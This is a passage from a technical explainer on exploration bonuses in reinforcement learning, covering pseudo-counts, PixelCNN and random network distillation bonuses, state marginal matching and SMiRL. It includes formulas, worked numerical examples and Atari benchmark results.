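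Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a state, and ρ′ the probability it would give after one more training step on that state. Suppose both behave like frequencies, with N visits to the state out of n in total:

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The left equation gives N = ρn. Putting that into the right one gives ρ′(n + 1) = ρn + 1, so n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

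This N is the *pseudo-count*. A few values show how it behaves:

| ρ before | ρ′ after | Pseudo-count N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 98.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.00101 | 99.9 |

A state whose probability doubles after one more look counts as visited about once, whether that probability started at 0.001 or 0.01. A state whose probability rises by only 1% counts as visited about 100 times. For small probabilities, N is close to

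1/(e^PG − 1), where PG = log ρ′ − log ρ

PG is the *prediction gain*, the rise in log-density from one update.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their scripted player alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real count. It also rose slowly during a waiting period, when the chicken never crossed, because the frames for waiting and crossing are similar.

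### What cancels and what doesn't

The pseudo-count is robust to some falsely high densities. If a model overstates a state's probability tenfold both before and after the update, a bonus of −log p falls by 2.3, while the pseudo-count in the table falls only from 0.998 to 0.98.

The pseudo-count doesn't protect against a density model that has generalized too confidently. For example, an agent might have spent 500 frames holding a key in front of a closed door and 500 frames without a key in front of an open one, but never held a key in front of an open door. A model that treats key and door as independent gives holding a key and seeing an open door a probability of 0.5 each, so it gives the new combination 0.25. After one frame of the new combination, each of the two probabilities rises only to 501/1,001. The updated probability of the combination, ρ′, is then 0.2505, and its pseudo-count,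 N, is about 375. The two familiar combinations also have pseudo-counts of about 375, so the agent gets no larger bonus for the new combination than for staying where it was.

Image models could fail in the same way. A model that has learned from a million frames to predict pixels from their neighbours will predict a new, plain screen well, and one more frame will hardly change the model. The prediction gain is then small and the pseudo-count large. Whether the bonus misses a new state depends on how much seeing that state changes the model, which Bellemare and colleagues did not test for states with falsely high density. They proved that the pseudo-count approaches the real count for simple counting models. This holds only for states that take up a lasting share of the agent's time, so it does not cover states the agent has never visited.

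For continuous states, the formula's result also depends on the units. In the first section, a band of gripper heights had a density of 100 per metre, 1 per centimetre or 0.1 per millimetre. If one update raises the density by 1%, the exact formula gives pseudo-counts of −10,000, −1 and 90. The first two are negative because 1 − ρ′ is negative when the density exceeds 1. The version with the prediction gain gives 100 in all three cases, because changing the units doesn't affect log ρ′ − log ρ. Bellemare and colleagues worked with discrete states and left open whether pseudo-counts are the right idea for continuous ones.

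### The bonus and Montezuma's Revenge

The bonus they added to the game's reward was

β(N + 0.01)^(−1/2)

They set β to 0.05 for an agent based on deep Q-learning (DQN) and to 0.01 for one with a separate actor and critic (A3C). At N = 0 the bonus is β/√0.01, or 10β, so the 0.01 under the square root caps the bonus at 0.5 for the DQN agent and 0.1 for the A3C agent. With β = 0.05, the bonus falls to about 0.05 after one visit and about 0.005 after 99.

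The 0.01 is in the same position as the inner offset b in k log(p + b), but it limits the highest bonus instead of the lowest. It is also easier to reuse than b, because it equals a hundredth of a visit at any screen size. In the key-and-door example, the new combination gets a bonus of about 0.0026, whereas a correct count of zero would give 0.5.

The density model, called CTS, was simple. It shrinks each frame to 42 × 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from neighbours above and to the left, using separate statistics for each screen position.

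Montezuma's Revenge was then perhaps the hardest Atari game for learning agents. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards are so rare that most published agents averaged close to zero. After 50 million frames, the DQN agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600. These were the best published results at the time.

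The bonus did not help in every game. With A3C, it raised the score on Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 but lowered the score on H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077. Its effect also depended on the learning rule. The DQN agents learned partly from the whole remaining return of each episode, which spreads information about a rare reward quickly. Without these returns, an agent with the bonus still explored more than one without it, but its performance soon deteriorated.

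Bellemare and colleagues also compared bonuses across 60 games. After 200 million frames, a 1/√N bonus did better than the prediction gain alone. A 1/N bonus did poorly, perhaps because it drops too abruptly after the first few visits.

### PixelCNN and its requirements

A better density model might give a better bonus. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced CTS with PixelCNN, one of the designs that assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

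A density model used for pseudo-counts should meet three requirements. It should train on each state exactly once, in the order the agent meets them. Its prediction gain should shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training steps, so that pseudo-counts grow in line with real counts. And training on a state should never lower that state's probability. Neural networks are poorly suited to these requirements because they usually train on shuffled batches, need a suitable learning rate to stay stable, and sometimes overshoot. The model also has to be fast, since every game step requires two evaluations and one update.

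Ostrovski and colleagues used a much smaller PixelCNN, trained it on the frames in order, and kept its learning rate at 0.001. The prediction gain then doesn't shrink fast enough by itself, so they scaled it down and replaced negative values with zero:

N = 1/(exp(c · n^(−1/2) · max(PG, 0)) − 1), with c = 0.1

The bonus was 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count, and the total reward was clipped to between −1 and 1. After 10,000 updates, a frame whose probability doubles has a pseudo-count of about 1,440, which gives a bonus of 0.026. After a million updates, the same doubling gives 0.008. When the bonus is small, it is close to √(c · PG) / n^(1/4), where n is the number of updates, PG is the prediction gain and c is a scaling constant. Multiplying c by 100 therefore multiplies the bonus by only 10.

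A new state can also receive no bonus because of how negative gains are treated. If an update lowers the probability of the frame it trained on, the pseudo-count becomes infinite and the bonus becomes zero, however new the frame is.

Agents using PixelCNN reached a higher top score than those using CTS on 52 of 57 games. PixelCNN's prediction gains were smaller and varied less from frame to frame, with clearer peaks at rare events. Ostrovski and colleagues think these differences made its bonus less harmful in easy games and more useful in hard ones. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, CTS averaged 3,706 points over three runs and PixelCNN averaged 2,514. A model's rank on image benchmarks is therefore an imperfect guide to its value for exploration.

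With c at 1 or 10, some runs reached record peak scores, including 6,600 on Montezuma's Revenge and 39,000 on Private Eye. Larger values of c also made learning less stable. If the bonus is so large that clipping cuts it to the same value nearly everywhere, the agent can no longer use it to decide where to go.

PixelCNN's bonus never quite disappears because the learning rate never falls. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept returning to one side of a room that offered no game reward, because changes of scene there still earned a small bonus.

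### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dispensed with the density. A network f̂ trains on the states the agent visits to copy a fixed random network f, and the bonus is its error,

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

which tends to be small on inputs like those f̂ has trained on. The bonus needs only a forward pass through the networks, which suits training on many copies of a game at once. Pseudo-counts are hard to scale in this way.

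The target f is a fixed function of the frame, so its output is never random. That matters because an agent rewarded for failing to predict the *next* frame can get stuck in front of anything random, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues saw this in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent with a next-frame bonus went back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether the next step would cross the boundary.

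They also treated the bonus as if the game never ended. If the bonus stopped at "game over", an agent that failed a risky jump towards a secret room would lose all its future bonuses, which would make it too cautious. The game's own reward still stopped at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, die, and start again.

The table compares these methods with the algorithms they build on. PPO is the learning algorithm that Burda and colleagues used.

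| Game | DQN | DQN + CTS | DQN + PixelCNN | PPO | PPO + random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
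| Pitfall! | −286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. But it trained on 1.97 billion frames, about 13 times as many as the DQN agents, and PPO scored 2,497 on the game without any bonus. The DQN scores are also the highest reached during training, while the PPO scores come from the end. These differences make the table weak evidence that copying error measures novelty better than density does, though it is still good evidence that the method works at scale.

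It also does not remove the risk of hidden states. If f̂ copies f well on a frame the agent has never seen, the bonus is small, just as it is when a density model assigns an unfamiliar frame too high a density. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new examples of that digit fell as the number grew. This shows that the error tracks familiarity on average, but it does not rule out exceptions for individual inputs.

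Their agents had other limits. After collecting the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping on and off vanishing bridges, possibly because such dangerous moments remain rare in their experience. They also seldom saved keys for the two doors at the end of the level, which requires giving up easy rewards much earlier.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two drawbacks of the method: the random network needs a suitable initialization, and the bonus fades as f̂ improves. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) brings back a count by making the target random. The target network defines a bell curve with variance σ² for each state, and after n visits the expected error splits into

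σ²/n + (distance between f̂ and the best predictor after n visits)

The left term decreases as the number of visits increases, like a count-based bonus. When σ² is close to zero, the target is nearly fixed, as in the 2018 method.

Pseudo-counts have also been applied to language models, where a "state" is a prompt with its response. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) rejects density models because training one on prompts and responses takes a lot of computation, and because it is hard to measure how a single pair changes the density. It also finds the bonus from random network distillation hard to interpret, and uses a coin-flip network instead. This network learns to predict random coin flips assigned to each visit. The flips average out over repeated visits, so the count can be estimated from the size of the network's output. These objections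 concern computation and interpretation, not falsely high density. They suggest that counts are still useful for exploration even where density models are not, at least for language models, though two works from 2025 are not enough to show how the methods compare in general.

### Matching a target distribution

Count bonuses fade as the agent gets to know its surroundings, so they don't leave behind a policy that keeps exploring. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, aimed for such a policy. The designer chooses a target distribution p* over states, and the agent's reward is

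log p*(s) − log q(s)

where q is a density model of the states the agent visits. If q is accurate, maximizing this reward minimizes the reverse KL divergence, as in imitation, but p* comes from the designer and not from demonstrations. If p* is uniform, the agent tries to spend equal time everywhere.

The density model now appears only with a minus sign, so overestimating a state's density lowers its reward and can discourage the agent from visiting it. In a world of 1,000 states with a uniform target, a state visited at the target rate earns zero. If q wrongly gives 1% to a state the agent has never visited, that state's reward is log 0.001 − log 0.01, or −2.3, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. Because this reward depends on the density's absolute value, it isn't protected against a tenfold overestimate as the pseudo-count is.

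Training is a game between the policy and the density model. If each responds only to the other's latest version, training can cycle instead of converging. In a small grid world, the agent moved to one half of the map, the density model shifted its density there, and the agent moved to the other half. Lee and colleagues stopped this cycling by fitting q to the states of all earlier policies and, when exploring, picking one of those policies at random for each episode.

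They tested the method, using a variational auto-encoder as the density model, on a simulated gripper with a block and a real three-fingered hand that turns a knob. In the gripper task, they treated the task reward as log p* up to a constant, so the agent in effect received the task reward minus log q. Its policy covered at least as many states as the policies of competing methods, including pseudo-counts with the same kind of density model. When asked to find new goals, it matched the next-best method's performance after a quarter as many episodes.

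Policies trained in simulation also turned the real knob further than those of Soft Actor-Critic, which varies actions instead of states. With five training runs, the p-values were 0.046 for the number of rotations and 0.019 and 0.001 for the largest angles in each direction, so the evidence for a difference in rotations is weak. Without the averaging over earlier policies, the method did about as well as a competitor based on prediction error. Lee and colleagues conclude that the averaging matters more than the choice of density model.

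### SMiRL and familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, restored the positive sign without using demonstrations. Their agent's reward is

r = log p(s)

where p is a density fitted only to the states of the current episode. After each step, the new state joins the data and the method refits p. The policy receives the parameters of p and the time step as inputs, so it can learn how its actions will change later rewards.

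Such an agent could sit still in a quiet world, but Berseth and colleagues tested it in worlds that become disorderly unless it acts. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and the board stays predictable only if the player clears rows. The model for Tetris assigned a separate probability to each cell of a 4 × 10 board. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly without seeing the game's reward, whereas agents trained with random network distillation built increasingly varied piles of blocks. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

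Like other rewards that are never positive, this one favours short episodes. A step of Tetris earns −4.2 if the model gave 90% probability to the actual state of each of 40 cells. SMiRL agents tried to end games early, and in Tetris they did so by quickly stacking pieces in one tower. Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invulnerable and let Tetris episodes continue after a lost game, keeping the earlier states in the data.

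The agent also explored too little in some tasks. In a maze with pursuers, it failed to reach a safe room until the researchers added a count-based bonus for new locations. This bonus doesn't simply cancel SMiRL's reward, because the count covers all the agent's experience while SMiRL's density covers only one episode. With both, the agent accepted unfamiliar states while searching for the door to reach predictable ones later.

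To see where SMiRL should work, Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of an agent's states, a measure of how varied they are, and compared it with that of random play. In Tetris, SMiRL lowered the entropy by 11.9 and random network distillation raised it by 1.5. In the Atari game Berzerk, the figures were 2.9 and 17.2. Since random play in Berzerk is already fairly orderly, they expect SMiRL to do poorly there and on most Atari games.

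The SMiRL paper reports no failures from falsely high density, and its use of simple models refitted at every step makes them less likely. But SMiRL would not correct such an error. Visiting an overrated state lowers its reward in coupled imitation methods and its bonus in count-based exploration. In SMiRL, each visit adds the state to the data and makes it more rewarding, so an agent drawn to a state by mistake can make it familiar by staying there.

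For the humanoid, p was a separate bell curve for each coordinate, with reward

−Σ [log σᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²)]

If the robot holds a coordinate ten times as steady, that coordinate's σᵢ falls tenfold and the reward rises by 2.3 per step, whatever the pose. The log-density has no upper limit, as with a Gaussian fitted to too few demonstrations, so the smallest σᵢ allowed determines the maximum reward for perfect stillness.

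When SMiRL's reward is added to a task reward, its effect on behavior depends on its weight. Berseth and colleagues chose the weight so that the two rewards were similar in size, and the combination sped up learning to walk and reduced falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), which applies SMiRL to energy pricing, found through tuning that a weight of about 0.12 worked best. Avoiding falls and steadying energy use both make states more predictable, so the SMiRL and task rewards favored the same behavior. They would conflict in a task like the peg, where the arm must leave a predictable pose to find the hole.
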